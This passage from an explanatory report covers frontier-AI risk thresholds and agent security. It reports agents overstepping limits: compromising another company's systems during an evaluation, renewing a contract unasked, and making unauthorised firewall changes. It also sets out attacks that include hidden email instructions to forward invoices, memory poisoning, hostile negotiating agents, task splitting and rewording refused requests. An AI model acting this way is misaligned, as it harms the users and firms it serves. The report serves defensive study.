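OpenAI uses the cut-off to help decide which kinds of risk to assess, and this doesn't require calculating how many people a particular model would kill. For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI compares the model's abilities with three tiers. A model in the lowest cyber tier gives help equivalent to public resources, or assists operations that use known methods. A model in the middle tier could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. With tools, a model in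 the top tier could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal.

The upper two tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds from 2025, in places word for word, so a model needs largely the same abilities to reach them even though OpenAI lowered the severity bar. OpenAI also has tiers for loss of control, which it mostly calls exploratory, but none yet for harmful manipulation.

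When OpenAI decides on a release, it considers the tier along with the scale and probability of the harm and the strength of its safeguards. If it accepts the remaining risk, it has to document why, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might stop being valid. Listing these conditions is useful because someone can later compare them with what happened.

### When a model reached the top threshold

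OpenAI has had to apply its highest threshold, Critical. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced changes to how the company trains and tests models. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect the abilities of future models and the environments they operate in. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had called the original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously,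 but OpenAI's post does not use that word.

The safeguards OpenAI described in August mainly concern models that take unauthorised actions during training and testing. One reason for them was an incident in which agents compromised another company's systems during a cyber evaluation. The planned revision therefore seems unlikely to change how OpenAI ranks fraud or harassment.

*Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI applied the two conditions it had published in April 2025, either of which would have been enough. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached this level, but Astra reached it only two weeks after OpenAI promised the update.

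OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026), so even a Critical rating does not rule out release. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework also calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but OpenAI did not publish one alongside this result, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to failing.

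### Access tiers

A developer can also give different users different versions of the same capability. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

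Anthropic had used the same division for earlier versions. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it sent some high-risk queries to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that anyone could use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners.

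The idea goes back at least to October 2024, when Anthropic described plans to judge potential partners on their overall trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. Vetting would compensate for safeguards Anthropic had adjusted. In terms of the classic formula, a successful attack has the same impact among vetted and unvetted users, but the threat is lower among vetted users. OpenAI makes a similar argument in its Preparedness Framework, where "trust-based access" is one reason the company may give for thinking that malicious users won't cause severe harm.

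Access tiers reduce the need for a single ranking for all users. The model usually cannot check whether someone has permission to look for vulnerabilities, but the people who vet an organisation can examine its identity and work. Developers still need to monitor vetted users, because a criminal could steal a customer's account or someone inside the organisation could misuse it.

Restricting access also disadvantages people outside the trusted group. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, beginning with a small group of testers, and it refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A small charity with no security team may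 be particularly badly placed, because it needs the help but has few credentials to offer.

### Rare catastrophes and common harms

One objection to thresholds is that they divert effort from harms people already suffer, such as fraud and fake sexual images of real people, to disasters that may never happen. This objection has some merit because of the single-incident rule. Suppose scammers used a chatbot to cheat 600,000 people out of $2,000 each. The losses would total $1.2 billion, but they probably wouldn't meet OpenAI's $1 billion cut-off because they would come from hundreds of thousands of separate crimes.

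Suppose an image generator lets someone with no editing skills make a convincing sexual image of a colleague. Of the five tests in the Preparedness Framework, this case fails only severity, because each image injures one person and the threshold is thousands. The route to harm is plausible, testers can measure whether the product allows it, and an unskilled person could hardly have made such an image so cheaply in 2021. The harm may also be impossible to undo, because copies spread.

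Developers reply that the frameworks are only one part of their safety work. OpenAI says its other safeguards address many less severe harms, and that it set a high bar so the worst risks would receive attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic says its Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns. Google says other parts of its safety programme cover risks outside its framework, which Google DeepMind (2025) says is meant to address risks in proportion to their severity.

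This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies ignore fraud. Developers can also reasonably rely more on monitoring after release for scams than for biological weapons. Relying on monitoring is harder to defend for sexual images, because improving the filters later does little for someone whose picture is already circulating.

The reply also doesn't change the fact that companies are less accountable for fraud and image abuse than for threats with published thresholds. When a model reaches a published threshold, it triggers a review or new safeguards, and outsiders can ask whether the company did what it promised. None of the three frameworks sets a level of fraud or image abuse that would delay a release. A company may work hard on those harms, but it has not given the public a comparable standard for judging the result.

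### Do any scores count an agent's permissions?

Most of these methods account for an agent's permissions only indirectly. ARiES has no separate signal for permissions, although they could affect its score for potential impact. In Anthropic's data, accounts that used only the chat product, only the programming interface or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. That finding concerns people who misuse an agent, so it is weak evidence about outsiders who hijack someone else's. Guru and colleagues expect the scaffold that an attacker builds around a model to become a better sign of danger than the techniques the attacker uses.

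OpenAI mentions tools in some of its capability thresholds, such as the one for a model that can attack well-protected systems. But the thresholds are based on what a model could do with suitable tools, not on which tools a customer has connected. OpenAI treats restricted permissions as a safeguard, and lists them among its defences against a misaligned model rather than against malicious users. A significant new feature can still lead to a new review if it might take the system past a threshold that existing safeguards don't address.

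OWASP, the software security non-profit, takes permissions into account more directly. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a rating from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws. It combines that rating with an assessment of the agent, including how independently it acts and what tools it can use. On its own, CVSS measures the privileges an attacker needs before the attack, which differ from those a hijacked agent would give them afterwards. AIVSS is still a method for rating flaws, so like STRIDE it would miss the criminal with the fake login page.

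A team can also work out the consequences of permissions without a formal score. Suppose the online shop lets its chatbot pay refunds of up to $50, and its payment software allows no more than 200 refunds a day. An attacker who took complete control of the chatbot could steal at most $10,000 a day through refunds. If the shop removed both limits, the same attack on the same model could cause a far larger loss. This calculation doesn't require guessing anyone's intent, but it is much harder for a permission such as sending email, where the damage depends on the message's content and who believes it.

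## What changes in the threat model when a model can act

A chatbot that drafts emails and an agent that sends them may run on the same model, but developers need different threat models for them because the agent's outputs can take effect without a person first deciding whether to use each one. This changes what attackers can gain, who can attack, and whether anyone can stop an attack in time.

### The threat model part by part

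The table compares a chatbot that has no tools, browsing or memory with an agent that has all three. Many products fall between the two.

| Part | Chatbot that only answers | Agent that acts through tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | The content of its answers, and whatever the user typed in | Also the accounts, files and money that its tools can reach |
| Adversaries | Mainly the user | Also anyone whose text the agent reads |
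| Routes | The user's messages | Also web pages, documents, tool descriptions, saved memories and other agents |
| Time | One reply, which a person reads before the next | A long task, sometimes over several sessions, with few checks |
| Reversibility | The person can ignore a bad answer | Some actions are complete before anyone sees them |

A chatbot's answers can be dangerous in themselves, for instance if they give a criminal the missing part of a plan. But a chatbot without tools cannot spend money or delete a file. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), suggests three ways to assess products that can do such things. An agent's "reachable surface" is everything it can access, do or contact. Its "effective blast radius" is the harm that remains possible with security controls in place. Its "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential thing it can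 bring about before it needs another independent decision. OpenAI's example is an agent that reads customers' case files and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot send a harmful one without that approval. But it has still read the files and might disclose their contents some other way.

The list of adversaries grows because an attacker no longer needs to be a user. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses OpenClaw, an agent framework that users instruct through messaging apps. The paper covers an attacker who controls outside content such as a web page, one who supplies a malicious plugin, and a legitimate user of a shared system who tries to reach other people's data. Only the last resembles a chatbot's usual adversary. The analysis omits the owner who uses an agent to harm the public, so a developer has to add that person separately.

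An agent chooses its tools partly by reading descriptions of them in ordinary language. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM agents security duality* that someone who can write or alter a description may therefore be able to steer the choice. Tools can also be insecure without being malicious. Deng and colleagues cite an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of the community-contributed tools examined.

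Attackers can use an agent's memory both to get in and to make an attack last. Deng and colleagues planted a false rule in OpenClaw's long-term memory, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. A chatbot without memory would have lost the rule when the conversation ended.

Even an agent without memory can take on tasks long enough for small errors to accumulate. If an agent performs each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. In reality the errors are not independent, and Xu and colleagues explain that an early mistake changes the situation the agent faces in later steps, which makes further mistakes more likely. An attacker who influences an early step may benefit from the same effect.

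Reversibility is the hardest of these differences to measure, but OpenAI tried to measure it for Operator, an agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of a version without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected tasks. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were at least partly irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The sample was small and no attacker was involved, but an attacker who controlled the agent could send the same email on purpose.

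### Instructions and data share one channel

NIST's point that data and instructions share a channel matters much more once a model can act. A model's input is a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text. A scaffold can label the user's request and the text of a web page, but those labels are tokens too. Even if developers train a model to give some labels priority, nothing in the sequence proves who wrote what, and a web page can imitate the wording of a genuine request. Xu and colleagues call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse".

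Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models lack an equivalent defense, because following instructions written in ordinary language is what makes them useful. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rephrasing the instruction until one version gets through.

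A model receives instructions and other text through the same channel. In a simple chatbot, this mostly helps users who want to override the developer's instructions. When the model is an agent, strangers can also try to override the user's instructions.

Even if agents could perfectly separate instructions from data, false evidence could still mislead them. Xu and colleagues note that an attacker can distort an agent's beliefs without giving it any instructions. For example, fake reviews might lead a purchasing agent to choose a fraudulent supplier, and a filter that searched the reviews for hidden commands would not catch them. People fall for fake reviews too, but a purchasing agent may place the order before anyone has looked at the supplier.

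### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 article about a compiler on a commercial computer system. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. It also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user entered the name of the system's billing file, which users had no right to change, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

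The compiler had permission to write to the file, so the access check worked as designed. But the user had chosen the file, and the system did not distinguish the compiler's authority from the user's.

An agent is in a similar position whenever it acts on text from outside. If a planted instruction causes an email assistant to forward a contract, the mail server receives a properly authenticated request from an assistant that is allowed to send mail. The attacker has not stolen a password or logged in, so stronger passwords would not help. The damage depends on the assistant's permissions, even if the attacker has none. This is why Xu and colleagues say that broad and long-lasting permissions make the problem worse.

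OpenAI's guide illustrates the missing check with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, but renewing the subscription means entering a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An employee would probably have consulted someone first, and conventional software would have stopped because the renewal fell outside its rules. OpenAI recommends giving agents authority only for the current task and requiring approval from outside the agent for new commitments.

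That story involves no attacker, but a fraudster could exploit the same gap by sending a fake renewal notice. The remedy works best for narrow tasks such as paying approved invoices. It is harder to apply when a user tells an agent to "deal with my inbox", because almost any email could be part of that task.

### Harm assembled from harmless steps

Suppose a fraudster wants to collect money for a fake charity. The fraudster asks an agent for a logo, then a donation page, a list of local businesses, and a polite letter to each. A real charity needs all of these, so a model that refused any of the requests would fail honest users.

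This is task splitting, in which someone divides a harmful project into steps that each look harmless. A reviewer who sees the steps together can sometimes recognize the project. In the charity example, even the complete record might look innocent, because none of the requests includes the fact that makes the project a fraud.

With a chatbot, people can also split a harmful task into smaller requests, but then they have to put the pieces together and use them. An agent can keep files, connect them and send letters, so splitting the task requires less work and skill from the user, even if the model is no easier to deceive.

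Outsiders can use the same method against an agent's owner. Deng and colleagues gave OpenClaw a series of individually harmless steps that together exhausted the computer's resources. Another of their cases involved no attacker. A request for a basic security inspection led to unauthorised firewall changes and eventually a complete outage, though each tool call was justifiable on its own. These cases demonstrate what can happen but do not establish how often it does. Still, a user approving the agent's actions one at a time might have agreed to all of them.

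Refusal training and permission prompts mostly apply to one request or action at a time, so a developer also needs a way to compare the whole sequence of requests and actions with the user's purpose. Anthropic's summaries of each account's activity are one example. Such methods require the developer to retain and examine more of what its users do, and a suspicious pattern may appear only after the agent has completed most of the steps.

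### One hostile email, two products

A clerk at a small firm receives an email that appears to come from a regular supplier. It contains a visible request for the firm to confirm some account details and an invisible instruction for AI assistants to forward recent invoices to an outside address.

In the chatbot version, the clerk pastes the email into a chat window and asks whether it looks suspicious, and the chatbot wrongly answers that it looks genuine. The clerk may still phone the supplier, notice the odd address, or get distracted and never reply. The wrong answer makes the clerk more likely to go ahead, but the sender gains nothing unless the clerk makes a second mistake by acting on it. The hidden instruction can distort the chatbot's answer, but it cannot make the chatbot forward invoices, because the chatbot cannot access the mailbox or send email.

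In the agent version, the assistant reads the email when it arrives and makes the same wrong judgement. It files the message with the supplier's other correspondence, which is easy to reverse but makes the clerk less likely to see it. The assistant then replies with the account details, and the firm cannot recall them. Finally, it follows the hidden instruction to search the mailbox and forward the invoices. In both cases, the harm is done once the mail server accepts the outgoing message. A rule that held replies to unfamiliar addresses until the clerk approved them would intervene before that point, even if the model had misread everything up to then.

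Some simple arithmetic separates the two deceptions. Let m be the share of hostile emails that the model misjudges, and a the share of those on which a wrongly reassured clerk acts. The visible request then succeeds at a rate of

m × a

with the chatbot, but m with an agent that acts on its own verdict. If m is 5% and a is 40%, the rates are 2% and 5%. That is a real difference, though not an enormous one. For the hidden instruction, a is practically zero, because the clerk would never have seen it, let alone obeyed it. The agent has made the firm vulnerable to an attack that would not have worked on its staff.

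The size of m depends heavily on how a company configures its assistant. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) ran 220,000 trials in which 11 models, under 10 sets of standing instructions, had to decide whether to follow the links in emails or block them. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions stressed security and 97% when they stressed efficiency. Litvak notes that an adviser's user still makes the final decision, whereas an agent's missed detection "is a completed security failure".

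The emails were synthetic, though the malicious links were real, and the models only judged the emails and did not operate a mailbox. GPT-4o-mini is also an old and small model, so its 97% is a poor guide to current products. The finding about configuration is more useful. Litvak also found that narrow instructions could backfire. When some instructions told models to check whether the sender's web domain matched the link's, detection rates fell by up to half if the attacker had made the two match.

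### When the other party is also an agent

An agent that arranges travel or insurance might negotiate with a company's own agent, which the user does not control. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) simulated such negotiations in travel, property and insurance, with 12 invented users and 864 attacks. In each attack, a hostile service agent used a plausible excuse to try to extract private information or get the user's assistant to do something the user would not want. In one, the service agent proposed cancelling a house-hunter's fertility consultation to reduce stress during the move.

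In the travel simulations, the success rate of privacy attacks ranged from 28% against Gemini 2.5 Flash to 89% against GPT-5. For the other attacks, which included unwanted purchases and cancelled plans, it ranged from 2% against Claude Haiku 3.5 to 55% against GPT-5. Claude Haiku 3.5 completed only 64% of the required parts of its travel plans in those tests, so some of its safety may have come from doing less. But Claude Sonnet 4 completed 94%, and only 4% of these attacks succeeded against it, which suggests that an assistant can be useful without being so easy to manipulate. It did much worse on privacy, leaking information in 56% of cases.

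These figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, working without human approval and unable to check the other agent's claims. GPT-5 also judged the results, including its own. The exact rates therefore matter less than the kind of attack. A planted instruction to forward invoices is unrelated to the clerk's task, so a well-designed filter might catch it. But a travel agent has to share some information with the airline to do its task. An assistant looking for a house needs to mention that its user wants three bedrooms, but not that the user is trying for a baby. Blocking all outside text or forbidding all disclosure would not solve this problem, because either would end the negotiation.

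### How OpenAI and OWASP draw the distinction

OpenAI organised its safety work on Operator around three possibilities: a misaligned user who asks for a harmful task, a misaligned model that makes a harmful mistake, and a misaligned website that tries to manipulate the agent. "Misaligned" is used unusually broadly here, since it covers a model that buys the wrong shoes by mistake.

The scheme is useful because the same action can have any of the three causes. If Operator sends money to a stranger, the user may be laundering it, the model may have misread a name, or someone may have planted the instruction in a web page. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases and emails, and in a test of 607 tasks it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. They can also expose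 a website's interference if the user reads them, but they don't stop a malicious user, who will confirm the action.

OpenAI also graded tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily it could be undone. Operator needed confirmation to buy shoes and was meant to refuse stock trading altogether. On sensitive sites such as webmail, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. When OpenAI later moved Operator to its o3 model, the *o3 CUA system card* attributed "novel risks compared to o3" to the product's ability to act in the real world.

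OWASP maintains separate lists of the ten main risks for language-model applications and for agents. The first list, from 2023, already included "excessive agency", which covers systems with more functions, permissions or independence than they need. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain that the project published the second list in December 2025 to examine the security of agents in more depth. In OWASP's (2025) announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the original list, said that agents had brought "a different class of threats into clear view" and that the older list would continue.

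This table compares the agent list with the 2026 language-model list to give some idea of how different that class is. The matches are approximate and do not reproduce OWASP's own cross-references.

| Risk on the agent list | Nearest risk on the language-model list |
| --- | --- |
| Agent goal hijack | Prompt injection |
| Tool misuse | Excessive agency |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Excessive agency |
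| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain risks |
| Unexpected code execution | Improper output handling |
| Memory and context poisoning | Data and model poisoning |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | None |
| Cascading failures | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Misinformation |
| Rogue agents | None |

Seven of the ten have a fairly close counterpart. For example, attackers hijack an agent's goal by the same means they use for prompt injection. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes goal hijacking as having no equivalent in a single exchange, which is true in the sense that a hijacked goal can govern many later steps.

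The 2026 edition of OWASP's older list also gives more weight to agents. It keeps the ten categories from 2025 but raises excessive agency from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. It also expands the entry on prompt injection to cover persistent memory and the damage a hijacked agent could do, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. OWASP (2026) says it drew on thousands of real incidents for the new edition.

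Accounts differ on how well those incidents matched the experts' votes. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Invicti reports full agreement only on the disclosure of sensitive information. The ranking is therefore a better guide to which risks deserve attention than to how often each one occurs.

Like STRIDE, neither list has an obvious place for the charity fraudster, whose agent is working as intended.

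### Two rules for designing agents

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three features that a developer or user should avoid combining: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the data and send it out. The clerk's email assistant has all three because it receives mail from strangers, can search old messages and can send new ones.

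Removing any one of the three blocks the route, and this defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If the assistant cannot send data anywhere, an attacker gets no data even when the model follows every planted instruction.

The rule is hard to follow because outside communication takes many forms. An agent can leak data just by loading an image from a website or offering the user a link to click. Users also combine the three features themselves. Willison criticises the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. Two tools that are safe separately may supply all three features together, and neither vendor can prevent it.

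The trifecta is also a rule about theft. An agent that reads hostile text and can delete files may do great damage without sending anything to anyone. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers this case. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
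- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, but then it would ignore new customers and still be exposed if someone broke into a trusted sender's account. It could work without access to sensitive data, for instance in a test environment, which is safe but of little use to the clerk. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft. Most firms would probably choose the last option and accept the extra work.

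An agent's configuration can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts by searching the internet without access to internal systems. It later gains that access but permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. The order matters because the agent may have read something hostile before it sees the private data.

Meta says the rule does not address uplift to attackers, the spread of spam, agents' own mistakes, or excessive privileges. It also says a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. A spammer's agent could easily satisfy the rule because it needs neither private data nor text from anyone else.

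Meta's wording leaves two more gaps. It treats a fresh context window, meaning a model input with nothing left over from earlier work, as a new session. But if an agent saves memories, hostile text it read on Monday can influence a session on Tuesday in which it is supposed to read only trusted input. A developer would have to treat any memory derived from untrusted text as untrusted. The word "sensitive" can also be read too narrowly. A team might decide that a public website contains no private data and let an agent edit it after reading strangers' comments. An attacker could then deface the site through a comment.

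Both companies' safeguards rely on human approval, which users often find tiresome. Meta expects it to be disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background, and is researching whether other AI systems could supervise them instead. That would bring back part of the original problem, because the supervising model could also make mistakes. Some developers are already reducing the number of approvals. In a 2026 entry among the *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* on his blog, Willison noted that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several of its paid plans, and described the company as "really confident" in it.

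### A difference of degree or of kind?

Someone could object that this comparison relies on an outdated idea of a chatbot, since chat products now browse the web, remember their users and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that OpenAI introduced within ChatGPT in July 2025, which combined web browsing, a terminal for running code and access to users' files in services such as Google Drive. Prompt injection was also a problem before products had "agent" in their names. Willison's list of systems in which people had found ways to steal data begins with ChatGPT in April 2023 and includes Google's Bard in November 2023.

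OpenAI's guide and the overlap between OWASP's two lists give this view some support. The guide advises companies to keep using STRIDE and ATLAS for agents, and says the largest difference is in how teams think about the system when they apply such frameworks. For instance, teams should treat the agent as an actor within the company as well as a service.

On the other side, Su and colleagues divide agents into five levels of autonomy and argue that each level brings a "qualitative shift". Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they compare agents with standalone language models that have no memory and affect the world only through text, a description that fits bare models better than current chat products. Their second level, which includes voice assistants such as Siri, is already vulnerable to prompt injection.

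Chatbots and agents, considered as whole products, are best regarded as differing by degree. Developers add browsing, memory and tools one at a time, and a product's label is a poor guide to which of them it has. Any particular action, however, either needs someone else's decision or does not. A chat product that automatically loads images from the web may already be able to disclose data without a decision by its user, even though it cannot make a payment. A team will notice this if it checks what the model could complete unaided with each function, but may miss it if it simply classifies the product as a chatbot.

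The distinction matters less for malicious users, who make the harmful decision themselves with either product. The charity fraudster could have had a chatbot write the letters and then posted them by hand. An agent mostly saves labour, but that can let the fraudster reach ten thousand victims instead of ten. It could also help if models refuse harmful tasks less often when they act than when they only answer, which researchers have tested directly.

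## Experiments that give chatbots and agents the same harmful request

Researchers who want to test whether a model is less likely to refuse as an agent than as a chatbot would ideally give it the same harmful request in both settings and keep everything else the same. This is difficult because an agent needs tools, a scaffold and usually a more specific request. Researchers have handled this in different ways, and some of their headline figures don't measure the difference between the two settings.

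### Browser agents built on 2024 models

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. In 47 tasks, the agent must write and spread harmful content, such as an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number. The other 53 involve harmful actions on websites, such as repeated attempts to log in to another person's account. Each task has a chat version and a browser version, which the researchers kept as similar as they could. The browser version typically adds a recipient or a website so that the agent can finish without further help. To avoid hurting anyone, the researchers built 40 imitation websites, which cover 77 of the tasks.

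GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent, without any jailbreak. The researchers then reworded the requests that the agents had refused and tried again.

| Model behind the browser agent | Tasks attempted when asked directly | Total after people reworded the refused requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 99% |
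| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 65% |
| o1-mini | 24% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 13% | 63% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 73% |

GPT-4o's result is the worst of the eight, so it is a poor summary of how agents behaved, even in 2024. Refusal rates fell the least for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 when they moved from chat to the browser. But a model that refused direct requests could still comply when they were reworded. Llama 3.1 had the best score on direct requests, yet rewording still brought its total to 73%.

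The comparison has several weaknesses. GPT-4o judged most of the results, including its own, and the researchers found that it made errors in both directions. They counted attempts, whether or not the harm succeeded. The judge examined a list of actions for many browser tasks but only text for chat, so the two rates do not measure quite the same thing. The experiment also used only one scaffold, OpenHands, because agents built on another could not complete all of the harmless test tasks. None of these weaknesses could plausibly explain a 62-point difference, but they may affect its exact size.

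### A payment limit, with and without tools

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) avoided the problem of rewording by using identical prompts in both settings. It simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting payments to get around it. The 250 prompts were of five kinds: plain requests for transfers, and requests that were ambiguous, required arithmetic, claimed authority or described an emergency. Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B each received every prompt three times, for a total of 1,500 runs: without tools, with tools in a bank that let violations go through, and with tools in a bank that blocked them.

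| Type of prompt | Llama 3.1 broke the rules with tools | Mistral 7B broke the rules with tools | Mistral 7B gave unsafe advice without tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 63% | 0% | None reported |
| Ambiguous | 85% | 76% | None reported |
| Arithmetic | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The abstract contrasts violation rates of up to 85% with "perfect compliance" in the text-only runs. But a model without tools cannot transfer money, so it could not have broken the limit in those runs. It is fairer to compare unsafe advice without tools to unsafe transfers with them. Llama gave no unsafe advice at all, so its change is still striking by this measure, even on the plain requests. Mistral's results are more mixed. The abstract is wrong to call its text-only compliance perfect, and on emergency prompts its unsafe rate was 18% both with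 and without tools.

The paper also reports that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic runs but completed them in only 41%, and treats the difference as harm that blocking prevented. But the paper defines the 41% using the bank that blocked nothing, so it is unclear how blocking could account for the difference. The paper may have divided the completed violations by all 100 runs, although only 50 allowed a violation to go through, which would explain why 41% is exactly half of 82%. If so, the difference does not measure anything about the model.

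Both models were old by 2026, and Mistral 7B is very small. The imaginary users made ordinary business requests that happened to exceed a limit, so the study is more relevant to an operator's rules than to misuse in general. An online shop that writes a refund limit into its chatbot's instructions has some reason to worry that the model will state the limit correctly and then exceed it.

### Which part of an agent weakens refusal

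An agent's input is usually much longer than a chatbot's, and it lists the available tools. Kumar and colleagues found that neither difference alone was enough to explain their results with browser agents. When they added a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests, only Gemini complied more often. When they gave the models dummy tools for sending emails and posting messages, the models refused about as often as ordinary chatbots.

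In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by turning a GPT-4o chatbot into a web agent one part at a time. They ran ten harmful requests three times each and relied mainly on people to judge the responses.

| What GPT-4o received | Clear refusals in 30 runs |
| --- | --- |
| The request alone, as a chatbot | 30 |
| The request repeated in its standing instructions | 28 |
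| Also a set of possible actions, to choose one step at a time | 22 |
| Also a record of earlier actions and web pages (the full agent) | 16 |

Chiang and colleagues suggest a reason for each fall. In safety training, a model's standing instructions mostly contain general rules, so the model may treat a user's request differently when it appears there. Choosing one action at a time may hide the purpose of the whole task, as task splitting does, except that here the agent does the splitting. When the model had to plan all its actions at the start, it refused in 25 runs instead of 22. The record of earlier pages and actions makes the input longer and lets the agent revise its approach. Supplying a list of actions had an effect only when the request was also in the standing instructions, which fits what Kumar and colleagues found with dummy tools.

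These numbers are too small to rank the parts. The fall from 30 refusals to 28 is a difference of two runs, and since each request ran three times, one borderline request could account for it. The researchers also added the parts in a fixed order, so the record of earlier actions might have a different effect in a simpler agent. The overall fall from 30 refusals to 16 is much stronger evidence than the change at any single step.

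*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang et al., July 2026) reached a different conclusion, using smaller models whose internal workings the researchers could inspect. The researchers had a Claude model change each of 400 harmful requests just enough to make it harmless while keeping the same scenario and tools, then checked the rewrites by hand. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in chat format and 3% in agent format. The user's words were the same in both formats, so this comparison is closer to the ideal experiment than BrowserART is. However, the model was not very safe even in chat format, where it did not refuse 42% of the harmful requests.

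Pan and colleagues wanted to know whether the model still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful requests, averaged them again over harmless ones, and took the difference, which earlier work had linked to refusal. Call that difference r. They could then score any new request by

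s = (h · r) / ‖r‖

where h is the model's internal representation of the request. A higher score means that the request looks more like the harmful ones. To measure how well the scores separate the two kinds, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For Llama, the value was 0.927 in chat format. Describing the agent's role made almost no difference (0.933), and instructions for using tools lowered it slightly, to 0.891. Adding the tool specifications, which tell the model what each tool does and what information the tool needs, lowered it to 0.740. A chat input of roughly the same length scored 0.916, so length was not the main cause of the drop. Two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern.

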